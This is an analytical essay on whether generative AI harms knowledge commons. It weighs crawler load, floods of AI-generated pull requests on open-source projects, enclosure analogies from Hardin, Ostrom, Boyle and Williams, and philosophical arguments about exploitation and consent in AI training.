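# Does Generative AI Harm the Commons? Training Data, Wider Access and Exploitative Deployment

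## What the commons is and what AI is accused of doing to it

A knowledge commons is information that many people may use, together with the community and infrastructure that produce and maintain it. Examples include Wikipedia and open-source software projects, whose code anyone may read, copy and change. Companies that develop generative AI, which writes text or code or makes images on request, have relied heavily on such material. Critics accuse them of exploiting the commons and gradually weakening it. Defenders reply that the systems give many more people access to knowledge and skills.

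A simple example covers most of the dispute. A volunteer writes useful code and publishes it under an open licence. An AI company copies it along with a vast amount of other code and trains a model on all of it. Someone who never learned to program asks the model for a tool to keep a sports club's accounts, and gets one that works. Another person tells the same model to find bugs in open-source projects and submit fixes. By evening, the volunteer has a dozen proposed changes to review that the sender hasn't read.

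Programmers have reported both benefits and harms. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database software Redis and blogs as antirez, wrote in January 2026 of being glad to have years of code absorbed by AI models, and called this a continuation of a lifelong effort at "democratizing code, systems, knowledge". Andrew Lamb is a maintainer of Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for querying data, and so reviews contributions and keeps the project working. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) reports that DataFusion's open pull requests, which are proposed changes that somebody has to read before they go in, rose from about 300 in the summer of 2026 to 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb thinks that most of the new ones almost certainly came from short prompts to AI coding agents, with little or no human checking. But Lamb also sees a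 large benefit in these tools, writing in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026) that learning to program has never been easier.

Other projects have had similar trouble. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) tracked pull requests that maintainers had flagged as "slop", or low-quality generated work. Their number rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026, and maintainers rarely accepted them. The count misses any slop that maintainers didn't flag, so the peak in May may not mean that the pressure has eased. DataFusion's backlog was still growing in December. A Linux Foundation survey, reported in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026), found that large projects suffer most and that their maintainers rank burnout as their top concern.

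### What can run out

Economists sort goods into four kinds, according to whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if someone can keep others from using it. The examples below come from *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (2003), an article by the librarian Charlotte Hess and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who later won a Nobel prize in economics for her studies of shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems.

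| | Hard to exclude people | Easy to exclude people |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-rival** | Public good: a sunset | Club good: a country club |
| **Rival** | Common-pool resource: an irrigation system | Private good: a doughnut |

Rivalry and excludability both come in degrees. A country club is largely non-rival until its tennis courts fill up. A paid AI service is also close to a club good, because the company can exclude anyone who does not pay and one subscriber's question normally takes little from the next subscriber. These labels don't determine who owns a good. Hess and Ostrom stress that a common-pool resource may belong to a government, a village, a firm or nobody. A private company can therefore own the servers that a commons depends on.

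Information itself is non-rival, so unrestricted access does not deplete a journal article the way it can deplete a pasture. Hess and Ostrom (2007), in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, give the example of Einstein's theory of relativity, which one person can use without reducing anyone else's ability to use it. They add that useful knowledge generally does more good the more people share it.

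Unlike the information itself, the facilities that store and share it have limits. In their 2003 article, Hess and Ostrom distinguished an idea from the artifact that expresses it, such as a book or a computer file, and from the facility that stores artifacts and makes them available, such as a library or the internet. For an open-source project, the idea might be a method of sorting records and the artifact a file of source code. The facility includes the site that hosts the file and the machines that test each proposed change. Lamb recalls that DataFusion's tests used to start within a minute or two. On some days during the autumn flood, they took more than seven hours to start. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, said of the crawlers that copy its pages, "Our content is free, but our infrastructure is not" (quoted in Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025, *Generative AI and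 the Future of the Digital Commons*).

In a 2020 book on how open-source developers work, written before AI coding tools were in wide use, Nadia Eghbal argued that the scarcest resource for much open-source software is a person's time. In the passages that *notes on eghbal working in public* (2020) reproduces, she describes finished code as a public good and its production as a commons. Attention is the rival resource in that commons, because maintainers have a limited amount and cannot stop users from asking for it. Danco (2020), in *Making is Show Business now*, calls the result an upside-down tragedy of the commons, because people can consume the code without limit while its creators are asked for more attention than they can give.

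That weakness predates AI, but AI removed a safeguard against it. Writing a plausible change used to take real work, which limited how many changes reached a reviewer. Wiles (2026), in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, describes that effort as "a natural gating mechanism". Once a short prompt is enough, submissions can grow without any matching growth in the hours available to read them.

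Some writers distrust the comparison with pastures and fisheries. Pollock, in *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, objects that it encourages a mistaken analogy between physical goods and knowledge, which is non-rival. This is true of the information itself, so a model does not "use up" the code it learns from, and the volunteer's files are still there afterwards. But the objection does not address complaints about a queue of tests or a tired reviewer. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, notes that copying a dataset does not diminish it, but hosting it, documenting it and keeping it accurate consume resources that somebody has to supply. Anyone who says that AI depletes the commons therefore has to name the rival resource that is running short, though a complaint about fairness does not require one.

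Data centres also consume electricity and water, which are both rival resources. Garrido-Merchán treats energy as a separate layer of the AI system, alongside data, computing power, models and knowledge. The accusation that AI harms the commons is about knowledge and the people and machines that sustain it. They could be harmed even if AI ran entirely on spare solar power, for example if a volunteer project received more bad AI-generated patches than it could handle.

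### Training, access and deployment

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, using a large body of copied material. For text and code, the model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the training program compares the prediction with the real fragment and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the real one more likely. After a huge number of repetitions, the model can generate new text or code without access to the originals.

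Crawlers, programs that automatically download web pages in bulk, collect much of the training material. Each download uses a little of the host's bandwidth and computing time. A crawled page is not necessarily used to train AI, since search engines need crawlers too.

Retrieval happens when a user asks a question. The system fetches relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question, and the model uses both to write its answer. Retrieval is part of deployment rather than training because the model's parameters don't change. A website's owner may see much the same thing in either case, since a machine downloads a page both for training and for retrieval.

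OpenAI uses separate programs to collect web pages for different purposes. GPTBot gathers pages that may go into training, OAI-SearchBot gathers pages for search results, and ChatGPT-User visits a page in response to a user's request. A site can allow the search crawler and block the training crawler. If it allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. Its category "AI training" covers using a file to modify the parameters of a generative model, and "AI use" covers giving such a model a file as input when the user did not directly supply it. The task force's working group has not yet agreed on these definitions.

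The volunteer's story thus raises questions about three things, and a person can approve of one while condemning another:

- **Training data practices:** what companies copy, whether they have or need permission, and what load their crawlers put on other people's servers.
- **Access to capabilities:** who can use what the model has learned, at what price, and whether through a company's service or through an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download and run.
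- **Deployment:** what people and firms then do with the system, from repairing a bug to sending out patches by the hundred.

Each complaint calls for a different remedy. If a company trained a coding model only on work whose authors had agreed, its users could still flood DataFusion with pull requests just as quickly. A cap on pull requests would protect the reviewers but do nothing for an author who objects to the copying.

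A critic may rightly answer that the three are connected, because without the copied code there would be no model, and without the model no flood. But the sports club's accounting tool also depends on that code and that model. If training is judged by everything people later do with the model, the good uses must count as well as the bad, and the verdict depends on a total that nobody can work out from the training alone. It is clearer to ask first whether the copying was acceptable in itself, and then to judge the consequences of each use separately.

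### The uniform, net and exploitation claims

"AI harms the commons" can mean that every use of generative AI harms the commons. A single harmless use refutes this uniform claim. The more modest net claim is that the harms to the commons outweigh the benefits, even if some uses help. The exploitation claim is that AI developers or users take unfair advantage of the people who built the commons, whether or not those people end up worse off.

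An invented example shows how the first two claims differ. Suppose AI has three uses. Maintainers use it to fix bugs in shared code, which is worth +5 to the commons. Volunteers use it to translate reference articles, worth +2. Other people use it to mass-produce unchecked patches, at −10. The total is 5 + 2 − 10 = −3, so the net claim is true, but the uniform claim is false because two of the uses help. The distinction affects what to do next, since banning all three uses would bring the total to 0, while stopping only the unchecked patches would bring it to +7.

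If the effects of different uses simply add up, the uniform claim implies the net claim, because negative numbers cannot add up to a positive one. But the implication fails when uses crowd each other, as they do wherever attention is scarce. For example, one group sending AI-assisted patches to a project might be worth +5, two such groups together +8, and three +6, because the reviewers can no longer keep up. With all three at work, removing any one would raise the total from 6 to 8. Each group is therefore doing harm, given the other two, but the project is still better off than it would be with none.

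No one has a common measure for a repaired bug and a maintainer's lost weekend. People also have to decide first what to count. The accounting tool benefits the sports club, but the stock of shared code doesn't grow unless the tool's owner publishes it or sends back an improvement. Someone who counts every benefit to the public may therefore find a net gain where someone who counts only benefits to the commons finds a net loss, even if they agree on all the facts.

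Exploitation and harm can each occur without the other. A company might train on a volunteer's code, make a large profit and give nothing back, while the volunteer loses nothing and even gains a useful assistant. If that division of the gains is unfair, it is exploitation without harm, though philosophers disagree about what would make it unfair. A beginner might also send in a useless patch in good faith, learn nothing from it and take up an hour of a reviewer's time. That is harm without exploitation, because no one has profited.

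Maintainers disagree about which description fits the flood, though the burden on the project is the same either way. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, suspects that many senders are trying to improve their public profiles for recruiters, who often treat accepted contributions as evidence of skill. If so, they would be benefiting by using up reviewers' time. Lamb believes that most contributors mean well, but describes the most careless as "effectively stealing my attention".

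### Who makes the charge and who rejects it

Wisniewski (2026), in *AI and the Destruction of the Creative Commons*, makes one of the broadest accusations, that AI has turned sharing from a gift into a liability. The essay gives three reasons: models absorb whatever is online regardless of licence, bots swamp public projects with useless pull requests, and attackers can use AI to find weaknesses in published code. The first concerns training and the other two concern deployment. Together these problems may well discourage people from publishing, but they do not establish that every use of AI does damage, and the essay does not weigh any benefits of AI against the losses.

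Khattar and Kostakis (2026), in *Mining the commons*, argue that a handful of rich firms are mining Wikipedia "at industrial scale" and turning volunteer labour into private models. They judge the practice "legally fine, but not ethically". Despite this strong language, they propose a levy on heavy commercial users and long-term obligations to fund the commons. These measures make sense only if AI firms may keep using Wikipedia on fairer terms, so their case rests mainly on exploitation and the cost of serving crawlers. They also assert that no value flows back from the models to the commons, a factual claim that is open to dispute.

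On the other side, antirez welcomes the training and expects AI to let small teams compete with large companies, as open-source software did in the 1990s, but warns in the same post against letting a few firms control the technology. The developer Simon Willison (2026) recommended the post while granting that much of the hostility to AI among programmers is justified. Molly White, who writes a newsletter about technology, thinks it is probably best if American courts find that training is fair use, the exception in copyright law that permits some copying without permission. White worries about how creators respond, because the paywalls and registration screens they put up against crawlers also shut out human readers.

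People who approve of AI tools are often also alarmed about the commons. Wiles reports building software faster and better with AI than ever before, but also writes that "we're accidentally killing Open Source". In a February 2026 essay, *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI*, Vincent and Pham reject both the view that online communities can wither away now that coding agents are so good and the view that AI is simply a disaster for them. They say the public still gets a great deal back, but as cheap access to services that private companies control and could withdraw or make more expensive at any time.

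## The ways a shared resource can be harmed

Vincent and Pham worry about who controls access to AI, Lamb about a queue that reviewers cannot clear, and White about readers who run into a paywall. These are different kinds of damage, and evidence of one often doesn't show that another has occurred. Hess and Ostrom list congestion, overuse, pollution and destruction as the usual dangers to a common-pool resource. They add that when information becomes a commodity, the public may have too little of something it used to have. Five terms cover the accusations against AI: depletion, congestion, pollution, enclosure and loss of contributors.

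### Five harms and how to recognise them

*Depletion* means that using a resource leaves less of it for later. A fleet that catches fish faster than they breed depletes the stock, and a count before and after would show it. To show that copying Wikipedia for AI training depletes it, someone would have to find articles that became unavailable to readers because of the copying.

*Congestion* means that people demand more of a resource at one time than it can supply, so each of them gets slower or worse service. Unlike depletion, it passes when demand falls. The evidence for it is a waiting time, failure rate or bill that rises and falls with demand. For example, a reviewer who spends an hour on a useless patch loses that hour but has new hours the next week, and congestion occurs when too many patches compete for them.

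*Pollution* means adding material that makes the resource worse or makes its good parts harder to find. A rising share of false or useless entries would be evidence of it, as would editors spending more hours on checking. A count of AI-written pages would not be enough, since some of them may be accurate and welcome.

*Enclosure* turns a shared resource into one that a private owner controls. Hess and Ostrom distinguish five rights over a resource: to enter it, take things out of it, manage it, decide who else may use it, and sell or lease the rights to manage it and exclude others. Anyone who claims that a resource has been enclosed should therefore identify something that people used to be able to do with it and an owner who can now stop them or charge them for it.

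*Loss of contributors* means that the people who make or maintain a resource stop, do less, or take their work elsewhere because of how others use it. A fall in their number is weak evidence of this by itself, because projects lose volunteers for many reasons. Comparing the community with a similar one that the suspected cause did not reach gives better evidence. Researchers did this for Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, by comparing it with sites in countries where ChatGPT was not readily available.

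One harm can lead to another. Congestion can wear out maintainers, who then leave, and a website that cannot afford its crawler traffic may block access for everyone. But each step needs its own evidence, because a backlog does not prove that any maintainers later quit.

### Why the overgrazed pasture fits servers better than text

In 1832, the economist William Forster Lloyd asked why cattle on English commons were "so puny and stunted", as Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons* recounts. The best-known model of a ruined commons came later, in the biologist Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which imagines a pasture open to all and a herdsman deciding whether to add one more animal. The herdsman receives all the proceeds from selling it, a gain of nearly +1. The extra grazing damages the pasture, but everyone shares that damage, so he bears only a fraction of −1. He gains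 more than he loses by adding the animal, and so does every other herdsman who adds one.

Suppose, for illustration, that ten herdsmen share the pasture, and that one more animal is worth 1 to its owner but does 1.5 of damage, shared equally by all ten. The owner gains 1 and loses 0.15, so he is better off adding the animal. The other nine lose 1.35 between them, which leaves the group as a whole worse off by 0.5. If all ten add an animal, each gains 1 and loses 1.5.

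The pasture is congested when animals compete for this season's grass, and depleted when erosion leaves less grass for next season. Hardin's calculation applies in both cases because grass is rival. It applies equally to an archive's servers. A company that crawls the archive gets the whole benefit of a fresh copy, while the archive pays for the bandwidth. The company therefore has even less reason to hold back than the herdsman, whose own cattle have to eat from the damaged pasture.

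The text itself is non-rival, so training on an article leaves no less of it for everyone else, even if a thousand companies do the same. Downloading the article puts a load on the host, but nothing a company later does with its copy adds to that load.

Hardin also discussed pollution, which he saw as the same problem in reverse. A factory owner who dumps waste in a river bears only a share of the damage, and that share is smaller than the cost of cleaning the waste first. Similarly, someone who submits an unchecked patch leaves the work of checking it to a reviewer. Hardin thought pollution needed a different remedy because air, unlike a pasture, cannot be fenced. He therefore favoured laws or taxes that make treating waste cheaper than dumping it.

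Hess and Ostrom object that Hardin wrote as if every shared pasture were open to all. Under open access, nobody has the right to exclude anyone, whereas under common property a defined group shares the resource and can keep outsiders out. Such groups have often managed fisheries, forests and irrigation systems well. An open-source project mixes the two arrangements, because only its maintainers can accept a change, but on many projects anyone can propose one. Maintainers therefore control changes to the code but have little control over what enters the review queue, which helps to explain why the recent trouble has appeared there.

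### What enclosure did to English land

Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, criticises Hardin on different grounds, arguing that wealthy landowners took the English commons before they could collapse from overgrazing. Before enclosure, farmers in many parishes owned narrow strips of land scattered across large open fields. The surrounding meadow, marsh and pasture usually belonged to a local lord, but villagers had rights to graze animals or collect firewood there. Enclosure combined the strips into separate private farms, bounded by hedges and ditches, and generally ended the villagers' rights.

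At first, enclosing a whole parish required every landowner's agreement. Later, the owners of three-quarters of its land, by value, could overrule the rest by obtaining an act of Parliament. The UK Parliament counts more than 5,200 such acts between 1604 and 1914, covering some 6.8 million acres, or just over a fifth of England.

Many historians have called enclosure robbery, while many economists have replied that it fed people. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024), in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, found support for part of each view. They compared parishes that enclosed through Parliament between 1750 and 1830 with parishes that did not. Because the parishes that applied may have differed from the others to begin with, the researchers used the rate at which Parliament approved petitions from similar parishes nearby as a source of chance variation. Enclosure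 raised wheat yields by 45 per cent in parishes where success in Parliament decided whether they enclosed. For the average parish, the researchers estimate a gain 75 to 78 per cent smaller, or about 10 or 11 per cent. Enclosure also raised the Gini coefficient for land, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, by 22 percentage points. Small owners could lose the vote, and some people who lost common rights received no compensation.

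Villagers who lost the right to graze a cow on enclosed land did not regain it when the land produced more wheat. Higher output therefore does not rule out enclosure, though it is a gain to weigh against the losses. People who point to how much more software AI helps produce and people who point to who controls the AI may both be right.

### Boyle's second enclosure movement

The legal scholar James Boyle extended the comparison from land to information. Boyle (2002) argued in *Fencing off ideas* that governments and courts were enclosing a "commons of the mind". A longer article, *The Second Enclosure Movement and the Construction of the Public Domain* (2003), gave the trend its usual name. Intellectual property law had once granted limited private rights and left a large body of material free to use. An author could own a book but not the facts or ideas in it, and the book itself became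 free to all after some years. Boyle described how private rights had expanded through patents on business methods and gene sequences, longer copyright terms, and a new European right over databases.

One of Boyle's examples resembles the dispute over training data. The Supreme Court of California ruled that a patient named Moore had no property right in a cell line that doctors had derived from his spleen, partly because such rights would make it harder for scientists to share cells. But the court also wrote approvingly of the doctors' patent on the cell line. It treated Moore's tissue as free raw material and the cell line made from it as property. Critics of AI companies say much the same about public text and the private models trained on it.

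Boyle also noted that many people can use a text or a gene sequence at once, so overuse is rarely a problem and one of the main economic arguments for enclosing land does not apply. The remaining argument is that creators need exclusive rights as an incentive. Boyle doubted that cheap copying had strengthened this argument, because the internet also lowers the cost of producing and selling a work and enlarges its market.

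A gene patent left the gene in the cells of everyone who carried it, but under the law at the time, the patent's owner could stop a laboratory from using the sequence. A resource can therefore stay in place and still be enclosed if somebody gains the power to keep others from using it. Training a model gives a company no such power over the text. The company controls its model, and anyone else remains as free as before to read the text, copy it, or train on it under the same law.

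Boyle's argument also weighs against using stronger copyright to protect the commons from AI, since that would extend the kind of right Boyle criticised. But property rights can sometimes defend a commons. Williams cites the GNU General Public License, a software licence that uses copyright to require anyone who distributes a modified version of a program to share it on the same terms.

### The 2023 warning about generative models

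Within months of ChatGPT's release, Huang and Siddarth (2023) warned in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* that generative AI might close off the commons. They argued that models depend on shared text, images and code but may flood the same commons with material of unknown quality, while most of the profit goes to the companies that build the models. They also expected some people to stop publishing openly, for fear of being replaced or of getting no credit. Those people might move to private platforms that block scraping, which, they wrote, "closes the digital commons off further".

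In their account, contributors withdraw, and platforms rather than AI companies restrict access to content and gain power as a result. They did not call this enclosure. Their paper was largely a forecast, and they said that researchers had studied very few of these effects in generative models, and none extensively. They also defined the commons as rival, which suits servers and moderators better than text.

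Two years later, Noroozian and colleagues reported a marked rise in the restrictions that websites place on crawlers. They also described a practice closer to enclosure in the strict sense. Companies hold digital scans of many out-of-copyright books, and some claim the exclusive right to use those scans for AI training. Libraries may still have the printed books, but training depends on the digital copies, which are now privately owned.

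### Williams's argument about the scientific literature

Williams, who works at the Center for Astrophysics in Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the fullest case for AI as enclosure in October 2026. The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The scientific literature is a commons. Researchers largely choose their own problems, pool their results, and use peer review to decide what goes in.
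2. AI models get most of their value from commons like this one.
3. AI companies turn that value into private wealth, return very little of it, and have no way of asking the contributors for consent.
4. People who use AI tools are swamping peer review and similar filters with poor work, which weakens the communities that keep the commons going.
5. The enclosure of land likewise turned common wealth into private wealth and destroyed a social system.
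6. AI therefore makes it possible to enclose the information commons on a scale that was not feasible before.

It is easy to accept that the literature is a commons, even though publishers already charge for access to part of it. The claim about value is less secure. Williams relies on an estimate by Kandpal and Raffel that the training text would be the most expensive part of a large model if companies had to pay for the work of producing it. The estimate is a good measure of how much the companies have saved. But a model would be worthless without either text or computing power, so we cannot use the cost of each to divide the value between them.

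On private wealth, Williams compares the trillions of dollars in revenue that AI executives hope for with the low billions that contributors can expect, most of it from Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over books. This compares hoped-for revenue with an actual payment and leaves out whatever users gain. Williams considers the reply that AI companies are like fertiliser makers, who sell something that makes the commons more productive, and grants that AI has produced a "staggering array" of new mathematics. Williams answers that most scholars do not work for profit, while the sellers of AI are trying to make fortunes. That may make the bargain unfair, but it doesn't show that anyone has lost the use of the literature, which enclosure requires.

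The evidence for swamping is stronger. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers, has limited how fast people can submit them. Wikipedia now prohibits nearly all contributions written with language models, and journals published more than ten thousand untrustworthy biomedical articles in 2025. These are signs of pollution and congestion, and they justify Williams's concern for reviewers. But swamping differs from enclosure because nobody gains control of peer review by flooding it, whereas villagers lost their way of life when landowners enclosed a parish because someone else now owned the land.

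The main objection to the claim that generative AI harms the commons is that anyone who could download a paper before a company trained on it can still download it afterwards. Williams concedes that "in a limited view, the existing commons are left untouched", since AI companies add new resources, the models and the machines that run them.

Private control can grow over the means of using a resource even while the resource itself stays free. If every family in a village keeps its field but one person owns the only mill, the families can turn their grain into flour only on the miller's terms. Williams cites a suggestion that machines might one day write papers at least a hundred thousand times faster than people do. If anything like that happened, no scientist could follow the literature without a model to read it, and free access to the papers would be worth little on its own. Commercial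 publishers have long tried to make themselves indispensable to every stage of research. According to Williams, they reached a stalemate because they did not control the researchers, who produce the papers, but AI could break that stalemate.

The strength of this reply depends on what would happen if the AI companies withdrew their services. If researchers could go back to searching and reading as they did in 2020, the companies had added an option and enclosed nothing. If researchers could not, perhaps because libraries had dropped their indexes and experienced reviewers had left, the companies would have gained practical control of a literature they never owned. The danger is much smaller if several suppliers compete, as it would be for a village with six competing mills. Unlike the loss of grazing rights, which happened when an act took effect, this loss would be gradual and would leave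 every legal right intact.

Williams does not show that science has reached that point, and says that whether a new enclosure movement will follow is a separate, political question, though economic incentives seem to point towards one. The paper therefore makes a reasonable case that AI could cause enclosure, but the damage it documents so far is of other kinds.

### Four hard cases

Suppose first that a company downloads Wikipedia once and trains a model on it. Every article is still there, the extra load is brief, and no reader or editor has lost a right. The download causes none of the five harms, even if the company profits greatly. Editors might resent the copying and leave, but that would be their response to it rather than something the copying itself did to the encyclopedia.

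Next, suppose a crawler fetches every page of a small archive every day. The text is again unharmed, but the crawler uses up some of the archive's limited bandwidth and staff time. Whether this causes congestion depends on how close the server already is to its limit, so a crawler that is harmless on its own could overwhelm the server if forty-nine others are already running. Hardin made the same point about bison: killing one only for its tongue wasted little when the herds were vast, but a great deal when a few thousand animals were left. If the archive requires a login to keep crawlers out, the crawler's owner still gains no control over the collection.

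A chatbot that answers from Wikipedia without linking to it leaves the articles intact and may even reduce the load on the site. But Wikipedia may lose contributors, because some of the readers who no longer visit would have corrected a mistake and stayed on as editors. Huang and Siddarth call this the "paradox of reuse", a term from research on Wikipedia that predates ChatGPT. Pollution would occur only if people pasted the chatbot's errors into shared pages, and enclosure only if the chatbot became the only practical way to reach the information.

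In the last case, a developer trains an open-weight model on the same data and releases it. The copying and its load on servers are the same as before. Once people have downloaded the parameters, the developer cannot cut them off or raise the price, so enclosure through that model is very unlikely. The other risks remain, because anyone can use an open-weight model to write bad patches or to answer questions without links. Contributors also lose a possible remedy, because nobody can recall the model after its release. Noroozian and colleagues note that there is then no effective way to make it "unlearn" somebody's work.

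| Case | Depletion | Congestion | Pollution | Enclosure | Loss of contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One download of Wikipedia | No | Negligible | No | No | Only if editors leave in protest |
| Daily crawl of a small archive | No | Yes, if near capacity | No | No, but the archive may close itself off | Possible, if the burden wears people out |
| Chatbot without links | No | Unlikely | If users post its errors | If no practical alternative remains | Main risk |
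| Open-weight model, same data | No | Only while collecting data | If users post its errors | Very unlikely | Possible |

None of the four cases involves depletion, the harm a stripped pasture most readily suggests. Enclosure depends mainly on access terms: who controls the models, what they charge, and whether people can manage without the models. Pollution, overloaded review queues and visits diverted by chatbots all result from deployment. Crawlers cause congestion both when they collect training data and when they fetch pages to answer a question, so congestion comes partly from training and partly from deployment.

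Training in the narrow sense, the computation a company runs on a copy it already has, does none of these things directly. But the commons can still lose contributors if people object to training strongly enough to stop sharing. Open Future's *We need frameworks that balance sharing and consent* (2023) warned of this "cooling effect on contributions". Losing a good maintainer this way harms a project whether or not the maintainer's objection was justified.

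## Whether taking can be exploitative when nothing is used up

Training a model on Wikipedia uses nothing up, but an editor may still object that the company is getting rich from work that volunteers did for free. Philosophers have long debated similar complaints about wages, taxes and the ownership of land.

### Unfair advantage, free riding and Locke's proviso

Exploitation, or taking unfair advantage of someone, often harms its victims, as slavery does. But the philosopher Alan Wertheimer pointed out that it can also leave them better off (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Exploitation*, 2001). Suppose a trader meets a hiker who is lost in the desert and dying of thirst, and asks $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker pays and survives. Both are better off than if they had never met, but the trader still seems to have taken unfair advantage of the hiker.

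Wertheimer compared the price with what the water would fetch in a competitive market, where neither side could profit from the other's ignorance or desperation. With several traders nearby, the bottle might have cost $2, so the hiker who paid $1,000 paid $998 too much. The trader's share of the gain does not explain why the sale was exploitative, because if the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, about 99.9 per cent of the benefit goes to the hiker. The hiker also agreed to the sale, so consent does not rule out exploitation.

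Free riding is closer to the case of AI, because it can happen without a deal between the two sides. A free rider enjoys something that others work or pay to produce, and contributes nothing to it. If the good is non-rival, nobody has less of it as a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the usual explanation of why this can still be wrong, which is that free riders claim a privilege while relying on others not to claim it. A tax evader, for instance, enjoys police protection that would not exist if everyone evaded tax.

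Robert Nozick objected that nobody can create a debt by forcing a benefit on someone, and imagined a gang that throws books into people's houses and then demands payment. AI companies cannot use this defence, because they collected the text themselves. John Rawls's version of the principle of fairness obliges people who voluntarily accept the benefits of a fair arrangement to do their part under its rules. But Wikipedia's readers owe nothing under its rules, and editors do not regard them as cheats, though most never edit a page. Anyone who accuses an AI company of free riding therefore has to say what the company was obliged to do. One plausible answer is paying for the load from its crawlers.

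In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued that people own their labour and so come to own whatever they mix it with, such as a field they clear. He added a condition, which philosophers call the Lockean proviso, that people may take from the commons only if "there is enough, and as good, left in common for others" (quoted in Goetze 2024, *AI Art is Theft*). A settler who fences off the last good field breaks this condition, but a company that trains on text does not, at least on a literal reading, because all the text remains.

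### The charge in four premises

*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) accuses the big AI firms of exploiting musicians, writers and artists by training on their work. Set out as an argument, the charge has four premises:

1. Contributors made much of what gives AI models their value.
2. AI firms gain from that value.
3. Contributors did not agree to this use of their work.
4. The return to contributors is unfairly small.

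If all four are true, AI firms take unfair advantage of contributors, and so exploit them.

A firm might object to the first premise by arguing that text is inert until engineers and expensive chips turn it into a model. The novelist Sloan (2025) replies in *Is it okay?* that without data, the software and chips are "empty vessels", and that there is no substitute for the open web. Copyhype, a blog about copyright, adds that nobody questions whether engineers, chip makers and power companies should get paid. These replies show that the text matters, but not what it is worth, since a factory also needs air and pays nothing for it.

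The second premise can hold even if a firm spends more than it earns and so has no profit to share. An employer who underpays workers exploits them even if the business later fails, and a firm can gain revenue, investment and market position long before it makes a profit.

The third premise is true of some contributors and false of others. *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI* (Perault, 2026), written for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, argues that anyone who can legally access information may read it, analyse it and build on it. On that view, publishing something openly is permission enough. But people can welcome readers and still refuse AI training. *Don't train your model on my novel* reports that a sizeable minority of recent novels carry a statement forbidding it. Antirez, by contrast, was glad that AI models had absorbed years of his code. Some people have no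 say. A worker interviewed for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) explained that the company owned its employees' code and could train on it whether or not they agreed.

A firm can answer the fourth premise by saying that contributors get the same useful tools as everyone else, often for free. A critic can reply that people who contributed nothing get them too, so the tools are hardly a return on anyone's contribution. All the creative workers interviewed for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* wanted to be paid if a model was trained on their work. This does not prove that anyone owes them payment, but the critics are not acting only out of self-interest. Most of the artists in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) made no money from their art, and often worried about artists who did.

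The moral conclusion depends mostly on the fourth premise. A critic who quotes a bad novel in a newspaper review uses the novelist's work, earns a fee and doesn't ask permission, but few people would call the review exploitation. So the first three premises are not enough to show exploitation. The hiker case shows that the third is not necessary either, since people can agree to a deal that exploits them.

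### Goetze's argument that AI art is theft

Goetze, a philosopher, gives consent a larger role. Goetze calls the wrong theft of labour, rather than a heist or plagiarism, because nobody has removed any paintings and image generators rarely produce near-copies of training images. Goetze argues that artists own their labour, and come to own their works by mixing that labour with things nobody owns, such as language, stories and artistic techniques. A developer who trains a model on those works without permission is like a baker who makes a cake from stolen grain. The baker has added work, but had no right to the grain. The paper is about image generators, but Goetze concludes that ChatGPT and AI coding tools involve the same wrong.

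Goetze recognises that this argument seems to apply to human artists too, since they also learn from one another's work without asking. It seems to follow that either most art is theft or AI art is not. Goetze first responds by appealing to norms. Artists share their work expecting it to inspire other people, but they had no such understanding with companies that collect images by the billion, so those companies needed explicit permission. Goetze compares this with social media, where people share personal details to keep in touch with friends, not to help a company target advertisements.

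Goetze also adapts Locke's proviso that taking from the commons must leave "enough and as good" for others. Copying leaves the images available, but Rawls held that opportunity, income and the bases of self-respect need fair distribution too. Goetze argues that image generators draw on billions of works and produce new ones so quickly that human artists no longer have "enough and as good" a chance to earn a living. In Goetze's view, royalties would not fix this injustice because the generators would still be as fast.

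If artists would lose their livelihoods even after being paid, the loss comes from competition rather than from the taking, which weakens the charge of theft. A model trained only on licensed and public-domain images might put just as many illustrators out of work. Power looms ruined hand weavers in the same way, although no one had stolen the weavers' cloth. Displaced artists may well deserve help, but so do other displaced workers, whether or not a machine was trained on their work.

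The appeal to norms withstands this objection but has a different weakness. New uses usually arrive before any norms about them, so the lack of a norm permitting AI training does not show that training was wrong. To show that, Goetze needs a general rule that taking information requires permission, and cites the example of secretly copying someone's notes, which are private, unlike the publicly displayed images in question.

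Philosophers still disagree about whether training differs from human learning in a way that matters. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, discusses James McIntyre's suggestion that freedom of thought protects people who learn from a work, but not machines. McIntyre doubts that creators have rights broad enough to need this exception. Bozenhard instead bases the distinction on responsibility, since artists can be praised for building on another's work or blamed for plagiarising it, while a model cannot be held responsible for anything it learns. Although this is true of the model, the people who choose its training data can be held responsible for their choice. Bozenhard replies that this may spread responsibility too widely, and leaves open what property right could follow from the distinction.

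### Sloan's argument that it depends on the use

In an early critique, *Can There be Art Without an Artist?*, Ghosh and Fossas (2022) called image generators exploitative, but thought that responsible deployment need not harm artists. Sloan goes further and judges training by what people use the models for.

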